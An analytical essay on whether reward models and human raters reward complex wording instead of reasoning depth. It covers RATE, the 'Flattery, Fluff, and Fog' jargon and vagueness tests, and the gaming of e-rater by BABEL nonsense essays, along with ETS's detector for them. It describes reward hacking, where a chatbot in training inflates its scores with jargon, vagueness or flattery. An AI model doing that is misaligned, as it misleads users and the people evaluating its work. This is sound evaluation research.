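Some experiments define complexity by an explanation's content. In one by the psychologist Tania Lombrozo (2007), people decided whether an alien's two symptoms came from one disease or two separate diseases. They favored the single disease unless the two-disease explanation was at least ten times more probable.

Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues (2017) suspected that such artificial puzzles exaggerated people's preference for simple explanations, so they used real questions, such as why China's population wasn't decreasing after 35 years of the one-child policy. One answer was that the policy exempted ethnic minorities and rural populations. Another was that people were living longer and wealthier couples could pay the fine. Participants preferred an answer that combined all of these causes. They also gave higher ratings to more complex explanations from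 sites such as Reddit.

Preferring explanations that give several causes is reasonable if all the causes are real, because an answer with only one of them is incomplete. But readers may also reward detail that doesn't make an answer more complete. *People's explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites evidence that people prefer longer explanations, and even explanations that add an empty label for the phenomenon.

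Lim and Oppenheimer (2020), in *Explanatory preferences for complexity matching*, proposed that people want an explanation to be about as complex as the event it explains. They ran four experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk. In the first, 286 people read short scenarios, such as a university having a great year, with one or three supporting details. Participants expected a satisfying explanation to be more complex when there were three details (5.59 against 4.95 on a nine-point scale). In the last, 253 people expected a more complex explanation when a scenario mixed good and bad news than when the news was all good or all bad (5.67 against 5.15), although the number of details was the same.

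The other two experiments used explanations that participants wrote themselves. First, 201 people explained the scenarios, and two raters scored the complexity of each explanation from 1 to 10. Another 523 people then rated how satisfying some of these explanations were on a nine-point scale. Each extra point of complexity was associated with 0.52 more points of satisfaction for the complex scenarios and 0.24 for the simple ones. The results only modestly support matching, because people were more satisfied with complex explanations even when the events were simple.

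The raters' idea of complexity had little to do with difficult wording. Across the written explanations, their ratings had these correlations with what can be counted in the text:

| Measure | Correlation with rated complexity |
|---|---|
| Number of words | 0.87 |
| Number of causes | 0.45 |
| Flesch-Kincaid grade | 0.36 |

Word count alone accounts for 76% of the variance in the ratings, compared with 13% for the readability formula. Lim and Oppenheimer noticed that the explanations rated as more complex elaborated on their causes rather than listing more of them. Participants may have liked the elaboration or just the length, and the satisfaction results don't show which because nobody varied the two separately.

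A fixed positive weight on complexity can't capture a preference for explanations whose complexity suits the case. Explaining a veiled racist joke takes more detail than explaining why a weather report is harmless. HARM's two experts could in principle weight complexity differently in these two cases, but complexity has a high weight in both experts.

### Assertive and complex chatbot answers

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied the kind of annotation that reward models learn from. They had five chatbots summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. For each answer, they gave the chatbot either no style instruction or a hidden instruction to be authoritative, to be uncertain, to use long words and technical terms "as if you are an expert", or to use short words as if talking to a child.

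The study covered 1,500 answers. One group of crowdworkers rated their quality, another marked errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were and how complex their language was. The three researchers also checked about 300 answers themselves for each type of error. Here are the shares of answers that each side marked as factually wrong, leaving out refusals:

| Instruction to the chatbot | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
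|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

The crowdworkers noticed fewer of the errors when answers were assertive. They reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did in the uncertain answers, but only about a tenth as many in the authoritative ones. Complexity made little difference, as they reported about a fifth as many errors as the researchers in simple answers and just under a quarter as many in complex ones. So complex language didn't hide errors, although Hosking and colleagues had expected that it might make a writer seem knowledgeable.

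They also conclude that complex answers contained fewer factual errors than simple ones. This conclusion is less certain, because the percentages match 11 errors in 59 complex answers and 15 in 60 simple ones, a difference of only four. The instruction to write like an expert could also have changed what the chatbots wrote about, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of vocabulary.

Quality ratings correlated with assertiveness at 0.68 and with complexity at 0.53. People may like complex language, or they may like the assertiveness that tends to come with it, since crowdworkers tended to rate simply worded answers as less assertive. If assertiveness and complexity correlated at about 0.78, assertiveness could account for the whole link between complexity and quality. A reward model with a complexity score but no assertiveness score could then give complexity a large weight because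 complex answers tend to be more assertive.

An earlier experiment in the same paper shows why ratings of single attributes need caution. The researchers gave crowdworkers some answers that belonged to a different request. The crowdworkers marked more factual errors in these answers, even though the mismatch didn't make the facts any less true. Their general impression had apparently affected their judgement of a specific quality. The annotators who rated complexity for HelpSteer could have made a similar mistake, such as rating an answer as more complex because it impressed them.

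### Integrative complexity

Psychologists also measure complexity in the structure of reasoning. Peter Suedfeld, Philip Tetlock and others developed one such measure, *integrative complexity*, largely to study political speeches and documents. It has two parts. Differentiation means recognising more than one perspective or dimension of an issue, and integration means working out how they relate. Trained coders score each passage from 1 to 7, where 1 means no differentiation, 3 means differentiation without integration, 5 means clear integration, and 7 means integration within a broader framework.

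The following two passages show how little this has to do with long words:

- "This post unambiguously perpetuates a pernicious generalization regarding female motorists."
- "Some will read this as a dig at women. Some will read it as a dig at men who look down on women. Which one it is depends on who tells it and who is there to hear it."

The sentence about motorists has a Flesch-Kincaid grade of 23.7, but it should score 1 because it presents only one view of the post. The passage about two readings has a grade of 2.2 and should score around 4 or 5, because it separates the readings and gives a condition for choosing between them.

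Integrative complexity is closer to reasoning depth than readability is, but it isn't the same thing. Coders score structure, not accuracy, so an explanation that weighs two mistaken interpretations in detail can score well. A post that is plainly a racist insult may have only one sensible interpretation, in which case the best explanation of it would get a low score.

Computers only partly reproduce the coders' scores. In 2014, Lucian Gideon Conway and colleagues published an automated scorer that looks for words and phrases typical of differentiation and integration. Its average correlation with human scores for single paragraphs was a little under 0.5, so it accounted for less than a quarter of the variance. A writer can also add "on the other hand" without having a second perspective. Trained coders scoring a sample of explanations would therefore be a better test of whether ArmoRM's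 complexity score tracks this kind of reasoning.

### When complex wording is a useful clue

Difficult wording is evidence of good reasoning only if well-reasoned texts contain it more often than badly reasoned ones. Suppose 60 of 100 sound explanations and 30 of 100 unsound ones contain difficult wording. An explanation with difficult wording then has a 67% chance (60 in 90) of being sound. If the writers of the unsound explanations start using a thesaurus, so that 60 of theirs also contain difficult wording, the chance falls to 50%, and the wording no longer helps readers tell sound explanations from unsound ones.

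Long words are therefore most reliable as a clue to a writer's ability when the writer isn't trying to impress anyone. Oppenheimer cites a finding by James Pennebaker and Laura King that students who used more long words in class assignments also had higher exam grades. His own poll shows that many students write to impress, so the clue can remain useful even when some writers do this. But it is a clue about the student, who may know more words from having read more. Swapping longer words into a given essay wouldn't necessarily improve it.

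In HARM's comparisons, harder vocabulary can't even be a sign of a more capable writer, because the same language model wrote every tier.

A difficult term also helps when it carries information that a plain one would lose. Calling a joke a reference to blood libel, the false claim that Jews murder children for their blood, names a specific accusation that "offensive stereotype" leaves out. But a reader who doesn't know the term can't tell whether it fits the joke, just as many of Eriksson's participants couldn't tell that the equation was meaningless. Complex wording is most likely to mislead when it seems to add information and the reader can't check it. HARM's annotators may often have been unable to check, since a coded joke is hard to interpret without knowing the code.

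## Experiments that change one attribute and measure the reward

Researchers can directly measure how a reward model responds to complexity by scoring a text and a more complex version that is otherwise the same. The difference in score is the effect of complexity on that reward model for that text. A counterfactual rewrite is a version of a text that changes one attribute and, as far as possible, nothing else. The plain and ornate explanations of the post about women drivers are a handmade pair of this kind.

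One pair proves little, and writing thousands by hand would take too long, so researchers use language models to rewrite the text. But language models rarely change only what the instructions ask for. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) proposes a correction for this and applies it to several attributes, including complexity. It tests several reward models, including ArmoRM, the source of HARM's attribute scores.

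### The effect to estimate

Suppose every answer came in a complex and a simple version that were identical in all other respects. The average treatment effect of complexity would be

effect = average of [reward of complex version − reward of simple version]

In a real dataset each answer exists in only one version, so researchers can't compare a complex and a simple version of it. They can instead subtract the average reward of the simple answers from that of the complex ones, which Reber and colleagues call the naive method. If the averages were 0.14 for complex answers and 0.11 for simple ones, the naive estimate would be 0.03. But the complex answers may also be longer or better informed, and the 0.03 would include any reward for those differences.

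The effect can also differ between groups of answers. Technical language might raise the score of an answer about drug chemistry and lower the score of a reply to someone who is grieving. Reber and colleagues therefore estimate separately how much complex answers would lose if they were simplified and how much simple answers would gain if they were made more complex. If 60% of answers are complex and would lose 0.02 when simplified, while the other 40% would lose 0.01 when made complex, the overall effect is 0.6 × 0.02 − 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.008. The figure for simple answers, which is negative in this example, is the relevant one for the worry that a chatbot in training will learn to add long words.

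The method needs a binary label, so HelpSteer's five complexity levels have to become two groups. This grouping hides any preference the reward model has for the middle of the scale.

### Why one rewrite isn't enough

Reber and colleagues used GPT-4o to do the rewriting. Whatever its instructions were, it corrected typos, tidied the layout, removed leftover web formatting and tended towards a slightly formal tone. A reward model may respond to all of these changes.

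One example comes from ELI5, a set of questions and answers from an online forum. The original answer is a short question that compares an "Orc IRL to WoW". GPT-4o lengthened it, writing out "in real life" and "World of Warcraft", then shortened the result again. ArmoRM scored the original 0.14, the long version 0.12 and the new short version 0.16. The new short version scores 0.02 higher than the original because the abbreviations are gone. The estimated effect of length is therefore −0.02 when the long version is compared with the original, and −0.04 when it is compared with the new short version.

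RATE always makes that second kind of comparison. For complexity, the estimate for each answer is

simple original: R(made complex) − R(made complex, then simple again)

complex original: R(made simple, then complex again) − R(made simple)

where R is the reward. Both texts in each comparison have now been through GPT-4o, so its habits should affect both scores equally. The averages over simple and complex originals give the two group effects, and weighting them by group size gives the overall effect.

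Some algebra shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Suppose the true effect is the same for every answer. Let a₁ be the average contribution of spelling, layout and so on to the rewards of the complex originals, a₀ the same for the simple originals, and m the same for anything GPT-4o has rewritten. The shares of complex and simple originals are p₁ and p₀. Then

naive estimate = effect + (a₁ − a₀)

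single rewrite = effect + p₁(a₁ − m) − p₀(a₀ − m)

double rewrite = effect + (m − m) = effect

If the simple originals contain typos that lower their reward by 0.04 and the complex originals contain none, the naive estimate is 0.04 too high. With equal numbers of simple and complex originals, the single-rewrite estimate is still 0.02 too high, because GPT-4o corrects the typos while making the simple answers complex. The double-rewrite method gives the correct estimate.

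Reber and colleagues prove that their estimator is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that rewriting leaves some features, such as the topic, unchanged, and that the features it does disturb add to the reward independently of everything else. The second is that the rewriter disturbs those features in the same way on average, regardless of the original text or the direction of the rewrite. This is why the same m appears twice in the algebra above.

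### Tests with a known answer

Reber and colleagues tested the method on made-up problems where they knew roughly what the answer should be. In one, they measured how starting a film review with a vowel affects its score from a reward model called FsfairX, which should make almost no difference. They then added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel. As they added more typos, the naive and single-rewrite estimates became more and more negative, as though starting with a vowel lowered the score. The double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. One review full of typos scored −7.6. Its score rose to −5.6 when GPT-4o changed the opening and fixed the spelling, and stayed at −5.6 when GPT-4o put the vowel back.

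In another test, they replaced the reward model with a classifier that judges whether a film review is positive, and measured the effect of length. They sampled about 9,000 reviews in different proportions, so that the samples ranged from one where length and sentiment were unrelated to one where every positive review was long and every negative one short. The naive estimate changed with the correlation between length and sentiment. The estimates from both rewrite methods stayed close to zero, although the single-rewrite estimate drifted down as the correlation grew.

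A third test estimated the effect of helpfulness on ArmoRM's reward, using 5,148 HelpSteer answers. Reber and colleagues began with equal numbers of helpful and unhelpful answers at each level of complexity, then changed the mix in steps until every helpful answer was complex and every unhelpful one was simple. The naive estimate rose with each step, while RATE's rewrite-based estimates stayed nearly constant. The true effect is unknown, so the test shows only that RATE is stable.

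Changing the mix replaces simple answers with complex ones among the helpful answers, and complex answers with simple ones among the unhelpful ones. Since the naive estimate rises as a result, ArmoRM must, on average, score complex answers above simple ones with the same helpfulness label. This correlation doesn't show that ArmoRM rewards complexity itself, because complex answers may be better in ways that a yes-or-no label misses.

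### RATE's results for complexity

Reber and colleagues used HelpSteer answers to estimate how complexity affects the scores of several reward models. The naive estimates were much larger than the RATE estimates, as they were for length and helpfulness. Using two rewrites instead of one also changed the complexity estimates. Much of the apparent effect of complexity in HelpSteer therefore comes from other features of the answers.

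The effect varies between reward models. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to remove several suspected biases of FsfairX, including a preference for length. Reber and colleagues conclude that the new model reduced the length bias less than the naive comparison suggests, and that it may have accidentally started to penalise complexity. A developer who removes one bias can apparently create another without noticing, especially if they check only with a naive comparison.

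For ArmoRM, they also print a random sample of rewrites with scores. All ten of the complexity examples began as simple answers:

| Subject of the answer | Original | Made complex | Made simple again |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conversation on the way home | 0.099 | 0.144 | 0.127 |
| A Chicago coffeehouse | 0.168 | 0.184 | 0.160 |
| An energy park | 0.067 | 0.012 | 0.019 |
| A football team's donation | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
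| The tailbud stage of an embryo | 0.125 | 0.136 | 0.133 |
| Summary of a news article | 0.172 | 0.141 | 0.134 |
| Online gambling | 0.085 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| A dam built in 1912 | 0.142 | 0.157 | 0.137 |
| Drama | 0.098 | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| The wife of an Ottoman prince | 0.172 | 0.194 | 0.183 |

Comparing the last two columns (the double rewrite), as RATE does, gives an average effect of 0.006 in favor of complexity (95% interval about −0.003 to 0.015), and the difference is positive for seven of the ten answers. Comparing the first two columns (the single rewrite) gives −0.001 (95% interval about −0.022 to 0.021). The sign depends on which comparison is used, but ten answers are too few to establish either figure.

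The two averages differ because rewriting an answer from simple to complex and back changed its score. The score should have stayed the same, but it fell by 0.007 on average, more than the estimated effect of complexity. The biggest falls followed visible changes in layout. The energy park answer was a bracketed label followed by a bracketed sum of money, and GPT-4o turned it into full sentences. The news summary lost its neat opening lines for author and date. In both cases, an estimate based on a single rewrite would attribute the effect of the layout change to complexity.

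An effect of 0.006 is small but could still matter. ArmoRM's training started with a multiplier of 100, which would scale the effect to 0.6. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that difference means a 65% probability of preferring the more complex version of an otherwise identical answer.

### Did the rewrites change wording or reasoning?

Reber and colleagues print one complexity example in full. The request was to say whether a passage about separation anxiety in adults has a biased tone, and to explain in at least 100 words.

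| Version | Words | Flesch-Kincaid grade | ArmoRM score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94 | about 14 | 0.156 |
| Made complex | 88 | about 17 | 0.162 |
| Made simple again | 77 | about 12 | 0.154 |

All three versions have five sentences that make the same five points in the same order. Where the original says the author "does not use" a biased tone, the complex version says the author "refrains from employing" one. The complex wording adds nothing that would help anyone judge the passage. Surface complexity changed while the reasoning stayed the same, and ArmoRM scored the complex version 0.009 higher than the simple rewrite. Only the shortcut reading predicts a rise of this kind.

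Length slightly confounds the comparison. The complex version is 11 words longer than the simple rewrite, and the request set a minimum of 100 words that neither reaches, so ArmoRM might have rewarded the version that came closer. If GPT-4o generally adds words when asked for complexity and removes them when asked for simplicity, its unintended changes differ by direction and don't cancel. In the algebra, m becomes m₁ for complex rewrites and m₀ for simple ones, and the double rewrite is off by m₁ − m₀. Unlike changing complexity, moving a vowel to the front of a review doesn't push its length or tone in either direction, so the tests with typos and vowels can't detect this problem.

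The assumption that disturbed features simply add to the reward could also be wrong. A formal tone may help an answer full of technical terms but make a simple one sound stiff. Formality would then affect the two rewrites' rewards differently, even if GPT-4o made both equally formal.

Some rewrites change more than wording. The original answer about drama was the single word "Drama", and the complex version expands on its "myriad forms and multifaceted expressions". The second rewrite removed the ornate vocabulary but kept the new content about human experience and emotion, so RATE's comparison excludes most of that content's effect, which is useful for a study of wording.

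Rewriting twice becomes a serious problem when the attribute concerns content, because the second rewrite may be unable to restore information that the first removed. One of the paper's helpfulness examples began as a summary of treatment options for anxiety, which scored 0.164. When prompted to make it less helpful, GPT-4o wrote "There are pills and talking", which scored 0.047. When prompted to make that answer helpful again, GPT-4o couldn't recover the lost information, and its request for more details scored 0.040. RATE's estimate for this example is therefore 0.040 − 0.047 = −0.007, which would mean that helpfulness slightly lowers the reward. Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives 0.164 − 0.047 = 0.117, which is much more plausible.

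The same thing would happen to a deep explanation of an offensive joke if the simpler version dropped the reasoning. The next rewrite could restore the long words but could not reliably restore the argument. RATE's complexity estimates therefore mostly measure the effect of wording, and they could be near zero even for a reward model that strongly rewards reasoning.

Reber and colleagues accept that no objective standard exists for a good counterfactual and that the rewriting instructions partly define the attribute. They advise reading the rewrites and revising the instructions until the changes look right. They also found cases where the attribute made no sense for the text. When asked to make a neutral question about folding clothes sound negative, GPT-4o described the clothes as "annoyingly the same size". Reading a sample of the rewrites is practical, and generating them is cheap, since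 two rewrites of 25,000 film reviews cost about $60.

### Comparing reward models with people

If making an answer more complex raises its reward, then to tell whether the reward model has made a mistake, researchers need to know which version people prefer when they see both. A chemist may want the technical answer, and a reward model that predicts people's choices should then score it higher.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) collected these judgements in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They studied five features common in chatbots' writing: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness. For jargon, they had GPT-4o answer 100 one-sentence questions that people had asked chatbots on the website Chatbot Arena. Following the RATE procedure, GPT-4o then rewrote each answer with "domain-specific terminology and advanced jargon" for a technical audience, and rewrote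 that version in everyday language for non-experts.

These two versions resemble the top and bottom of HelpSteer's complexity scale, so the jargon test varies something close to what ArmoRM's complexity score imitates. But unlike the length instructions, the jargon instructions don't require GPT-4o to keep everything else the same. In the paper's illustration, the plain version states that exercise helps with blood pressure and body weight. The jargon version uses harder words, such as "hemodynamic homeostasis," but also adds a mechanism, the breakdown of fat cells.

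Three people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies, judged each pair, and the majority decided. People preferred the jargon in 20.9% of the 91 pairs with a clear result. Four reward models preferred it 47.5% of the time on average. All four were trained on Skywork, a large collection of preference data that includes HelpSteer2.

The reward models chose jargon slightly less than half the time, while people usually rejected it. The models therefore did not favor jargon, but they failed to penalise it. They disagreed with the majority on more than 50% of the jargon pairs, and choosing at random would produce disagreement on about half, whatever people preferred. The models' choices about jargon therefore contained almost no information about people's choices.

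Majority voting makes the gap look larger than it would be for individuals. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an average agreement of 77.3% with the majority in the jargon pairs. If the dissenters chose the other answer and were equally common on both sides, the share of individual votes for jargon was

0.209 × 0.773 + 0.791 × 0.227 = 0.34

A reward model trained on one person's choice per pair should arguably match this 34% rather than the majority's 21%. By that standard, the reward models' 47.5% is too high by about 13 points instead of 27.

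### Vague answers that sound comprehensive

The vagueness test comes closer to testing depth of reasoning. GPT-4o first rewrote each answer to sound comprehensive by mentioning many aspects of the topic without explaining any of them. It then rewrote the vague version to cover the most relevant aspect in more depth, at about the same length. The 100 questions were about language technology research, and three of the researchers judged the answers because the material required expertise.

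The reward models scored the vague version higher about 61% of the time, and their rankings again differed from people's on more than half of the pairs. If these models rewarded depth of explanation, they should have scored the specific version higher far more often.

Two features of the test weaken this conclusion. The judges had designed the experiment and could probably recognise the vague versions, so they may have preferred specific answers more strongly than other experts would. The answers in the printed example also differ in format, since the specific one is ordinary prose and the vague one is a series of headed points such as "Data Utilization" and "Ongoing Challenges". In the separate test of list formatting, the models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, so some of their apparent preference for vagueness may have been a preference for lists.

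Chatbots used as judges did no better on vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which differed most from people on vagueness and length. The chatbots also preferred the flattering version in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about 50%.

### Where the tolerance for jargon could come from

Bharadwaj and colleagues looked for an explanation in the training data. They had GPT-4o label jargon in 2,500 of the Skywork comparisons. When only one answer contained jargon, that answer was preferred in 54.4% of cases. For list formatting, the figure was 65.5%.

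Answers with jargon won 54% of the comparisons in the training data, but only 21% when GPT-4o had added the jargon on request. In ordinary data, jargon probably accompanies something that people want, such as expertise, and the rewrites add jargon without it. This matches the depth and stand-in readings of complexity in general. The two percentages are only loosely comparable, because the questions and judges were different and the rewrites may have used heavier jargon than chatbots normally do.

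The researchers argue that reward models amplify weak patterns in the training data. Across all five features, a feature's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices in the rewritten pairs and at +0.36 with a reward model's choices. Jargon doesn't clearly fit this explanation, because a reward model that had learned only the pattern in the training data would choose jargon 54% of the time, and the four models chose it less often than that. They had learned to avoid jargon somewhat, but much less than people do.

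### Training the preference away

To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues used a technique called counterfactual data augmentation to create new training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither answer contained jargon, used GPT-4o to add jargon to the rejected answer, and kept the original preference. They combined 750 of these pairs with 250 ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena and trained the reward models further on the mixture.

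The table shows the changes in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Feature | How often the models chose the altered answer | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Jargon | −25.8 (−39.1 to −12.5) | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Vagueness | −29.8 (−43.2 to −16.5) | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Length | −15.2 (−29.7 to −0.7) | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List formatting | −10.0 (−20.2 to 0.2) | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
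| Flattery | −7.9 (−22.8 to 6.9) | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The extra training helped most with jargon and vagueness. Afterward, the reward models chose the answer with jargon in about 22% of pairs, almost exactly as often as people did, and their scores on RewardBench hardly changed. The training seems to have overcorrected for lists and flattery, where the models had not been choosing the altered answer more often than people did. Training on jargon, vagueness and length together worked about as well as training on each separately, but lowered RewardBench scores by roughly 0.9%.

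Matching people's overall rate is easier than matching their choices. Suppose a reward model's choices on jargon are unrelated to people's, and people choose jargon 20.9% of the time. If the model chooses it 47.5% of the time, they disagree on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 48.5% of pairs. If the model's rate falls to 21.7%, they disagree on 33.5%. Disagreement therefore drops by 15 points, compared with the reported 17, even though the model has learned nothing about when people want jargon. A model that always rejected jargon would disagree with people on 20.9% of pairs, less often than the retrained models do.

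In all 750 altered training pairs, the answer with jargon was also the one that people had already rejected, so a reward model could get every new pair right by scoring jargon lower in general. The pairs were therefore unlikely to teach it anything subtler. This could do harm when the model scores explanations of offensive posts. "Blood libel" is a specialised term, and a reward model trained this way might prefer an explanation that replaces it with the vaguer "an offensive stereotype".

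Bharadwaj and colleagues tested only single questions in English, and they caution that artificial rewrites may not cover the ways these features occur naturally.

### Single comparisons and changes inside the model

Averages can hide cases in which wording decides the outcome. *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations* starts with one comparison and looks for changes to the text that reverse the reward model's choice. Working with pairs makes sense because a single reward has no direct meaning. Reber and colleagues regard this approach as a complement to RATE, which averages over many texts and doesn't explain individual decisions.

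Suppose ArmoRM gives one explanation 0.12 and another 0.10. If simplifying the first lowers its score to 0.11, it still wins, but if its score falls to 0.09, it loses, which means it needed the complex wording to win. Among the ten sampled answers, only the one about the coffeehouse had complex and simple rewrites that scored more than 0.02 apart. Wording alone would therefore seldom reverse a choice between explanations 0.02 apart, though it could easily decide closer comparisons.

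With ArmoRM, researchers could also leave the text alone and change the numbers inside the model. Let h be the list of numbers in the model's last layer and u the list of weights that turns them into the complexity score. Replacing h with

h′ = h − (u·h ÷ u·u) × u

gives every text a complexity score of zero while changing h as little as possible. (The dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.) Another attribute, with weights k, then changes by

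−(k·u ÷ u·u) × complexity score

If the ratio k·u ÷ u·u is 0.5 for coherence, a text with a complexity score of 0.6 also loses 0.3 from its coherence score. Removing complexity therefore removes whatever it shares with coherence, correctness and the other attributes, which could include good reasoning. A rewrite may instead change features that nobody intended to change, but a person can read the two texts and see what changed.

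## What happens when writers and models aim at a surface measure

Most of the texts discussed so far came from writers who had no reason to aim for a high complexity score. A surface measure can predict quality well in such texts but stop doing so once writers learn what earns marks. Chatbot training creates the same pressure, because it makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well. Automated essay grading has the longest record of this problem, because computers have been grading essays for about sixty years and students have strong reasons to want high marks.

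### Trins and proxes

Ellis Page, who began a project on grading essays by computer in December 1964, coined the words "trin" and "prox". In *Statistical and Linguistic Strategies in the Computer Grading of Essays* (1967), he defines a trin as an intrinsic quality that a human judge cares about, such as apt word choice. A prox is something a computer can measure that approximates the trin or correlates with it, such as the proportion of uncommon words. Reasoning depth is a trin, and the Flesch-Kincaid grade is a prox. ArmoRM's complexity score is also a prox if we use it to judge reasoning, since it predicts how an annotator would have rated the wording.

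Page's group had at least four teachers judge each of 272 high-school essays. A program then measured 30 proxes in every essay, and a regression combined them to predict the teachers' judgements. These are five of the 30:

| Prox | Correlation with teachers' judgement | Standardised weight |
|---|---|---|
| Average word length | 0.51 | 0.12 |
| Variation in word length | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Common words | −0.48 | −0.07 |
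| Essay length in words | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Average sentence length | 0.04 | −0.13 |

The three vocabulary measures overlap, so the regression divided the weight among them and gave almost none to common words, despite their strong correlation. Sentence length, which makes up half of the Flesch-Kincaid formula, was almost unrelated to the teachers' judgements.

Together, the 30 proxes correlated at 0.71 with those judgements. In a further test, the program learned its weights from 138 essays, and then the program and four teachers graded 138 essays by other students. The correlations between pairs of graders ranged from 0.44 to 0.61, and Page printed them without saying which of the five graders was the computer.

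Another of his results matters more for the depth reading. Eight teachers rated each of 256 essays on five qualities, including ideas and style. After a correction for chance, the same 30 proxes predicted the ratings of ideas (0.68) about as well as the ratings of style (0.69), although none of the proxes measures ideas and the program largely ignored word order. Probably either students with good ideas also used longer words and wrote longer essays, or the teachers' general impression of an essay affected all five ratings. ArmoRM's complexity score might likewise measure only wording, even if it correlated well with people's ratings of reasoning.

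Page knew that proxes were substitutes. Nearly thirty years later, while testing a newer version on 1,314 essays, he told Education Week (1995) that the goal was to measure the trins but that "the 'proxes' do a good job".

### E-rater and its agreement with people

Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE and TOEFL exams, has used an essay-scoring program called e-rater since 1999. *Automated Essay Scoring With E-rater V.2.0* (Attali and Burstein, 2004) describes a version with 12 features. Four are rates of errors in grammar, usage, mechanics and style. Two concern the essay's structure, such as whether it has a thesis, three main points with support, and a conclusion. Two compare its vocabulary with that of human-graded essays on the same topic, and one is its length.

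The remaining three features measure the words themselves. The first two are the share of different words in the essay and the average number of letters per word. For the third, the program looks up how common each word is and takes the fifth-lowest value as the essay's vocabulary level. A student could therefore change an essay's vocabulary level by using five memorised rare words.

Attali and Burstein fitted weights to human scores with essay length left out. On average, word length got 10% of the total weight, vocabulary level got 8%, and the two structural features together got 40%. Essay length was the best single predictor of human scores, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.83 depending on the exam or school grade. An unrestricted regression would have given it a large weight, so the researchers fixed its share by hand. Limiting its influence barely reduced the program's accuracy. In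 one set of business-school admission essays, agreement with people (kappa) rose from 0.42 with no weight on length to 0.46 at 20%, then fell to 0.44 at higher shares.

To measure agreement without the noise in single scores, they used two essays from each of 1,987 students. The e-rater score on one essay had a correlation of 0.51 with a person's score on the other. The reliabilities were 0.60 for e-rater and 0.50 for a single human grader, so the corrected correlation is

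0.51 ÷ √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.93

Apart from noise, e-rater and people ranked the students in nearly the same order, but this doesn't show that they were judging the same thing. Attali and Burstein (2006) point out in *Automated Essay Scoring With e-rater® V.2* that a program that counted only words could agree with human graders almost as well as the graders agree with one another, yet clearly wouldn't be valid. They also discuss an objection that Page listed in 1995, that scoring programs may work only for essays written in "good faith", and they think researchers had done too little to test it.

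### Essays without meaning

Les Perelman, a retired writing teacher from MIT, tested it in 2014 with three undergraduates. Their program, the BABEL Generator, takes up to three keywords and produces grammatical-looking nonsense full of rare words. One of its essays includes the question, "Why is imaginativeness so pulverous to happenstance?" Perelman (2020) recounts in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that the team based the design largely on ETS's published description of e-rater and finished it in four weekly meetings.

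They submitted the essays to a practice website for the GRE, where e-rater scores them from 1 to 6. Of 38 scored essays, 16 got a 6, 18 got a 5 and four got a 4, an average of 5.3. The site's automatic comments praised essays like these for taking "a clear and insightful position on the issue". The scores and word counts that Perelman lists in *BABEL Generator* show how much length contributed:

| Words | Essays | Scored 4 | Scored 5 | Scored 6 |
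|---|---|---|---|---|
| 481 to 536 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 558 to 896 | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 910 to 998 | 26 | 0 | 11 | 15 |

Rare words alone therefore didn't earn the top score. Perelman made many of the longer essays by generating two from the same keywords and mixing their paragraphs. He also cites a report that early scoring programs made the opposite error, giving the 271-word Gettysburg Address only 2s and 3s.

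The experiment shows that e-rater could give nonsense a high score, but not how much of the score came from vocabulary, because every essay combined rare words with clean spelling and the expected transitions. Measuring the effect of vocabulary would require comparing these essays with equally meaningless ones written in plain words.

An ETS experiment from the same year did isolate vocabulary. Bejar and colleagues replaced up to 5% of the words in GRE essays with longer, rarer synonyms, and 80% to 90% of the e-rater scores stayed the same. Because e-rater rounds its scores, a small gain shows up only in essays near a rounding boundary. If the other 10% to 20% all rose by one mark, the average gain was 0.1 to 0.2 marks. Perelman also objects that 5% is only ten words in a 200-word essay.

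The small effect is roughly what we should expect from the published features. If each replacement adds four letters, changing 5% of the words raises average word length by 0.2 letters, or 0.4 standard deviations in the 2004 data. Word length has a weight of 10%, so this adds only 0.04 standard deviations to the weighted average. A BABEL essay uses long, uncommon words throughout. Word length and vocabulary level together have 18% of the weight, so an essay five standard deviations above average on both would gain 0.9. An essay would gain the same amount by being 0.9 standard deviations better on every feature.

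### The ETS detector

ETS tested the generator on a much larger scale. Cahill, Chodorow and Flor (2018), in *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays*, produced 106,239 BABEL essays for five exam tasks. The 2014 version of e-rater gave most of them a 4 or a 5. The 2016 version, which added features for coherence and grammar, gave many of them a 3, but the scores didn't change on one task, which asks students to compare two sources. The researchers accept that the new scores were still much too high.

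The vocabulary sophistication values of the BABEL essays didn't overlap with those of real essays that had similar e-rater scores. E-rater is a linear model, so it kept adding credit for values that no student reached. The same extreme values made the nonsense easy to detect. A classifier trained on e-rater's own features separated BABEL essays from real ones with no errors in 41,260 test cases. ETS later patented the method (Cahill, Chodorow and Flor, 2023).

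A detector also has to avoid flagging honest students' essays. Cahill and colleagues ran theirs on 434,656 essays from real exams, and it flagged 90, based on the sum of their counts by task (the abstract gives 76, the number for one task). Human graders had marked 58 of the 90 as impossible to score and had given 31 the lowest score of 1 and the remaining essay a 2.

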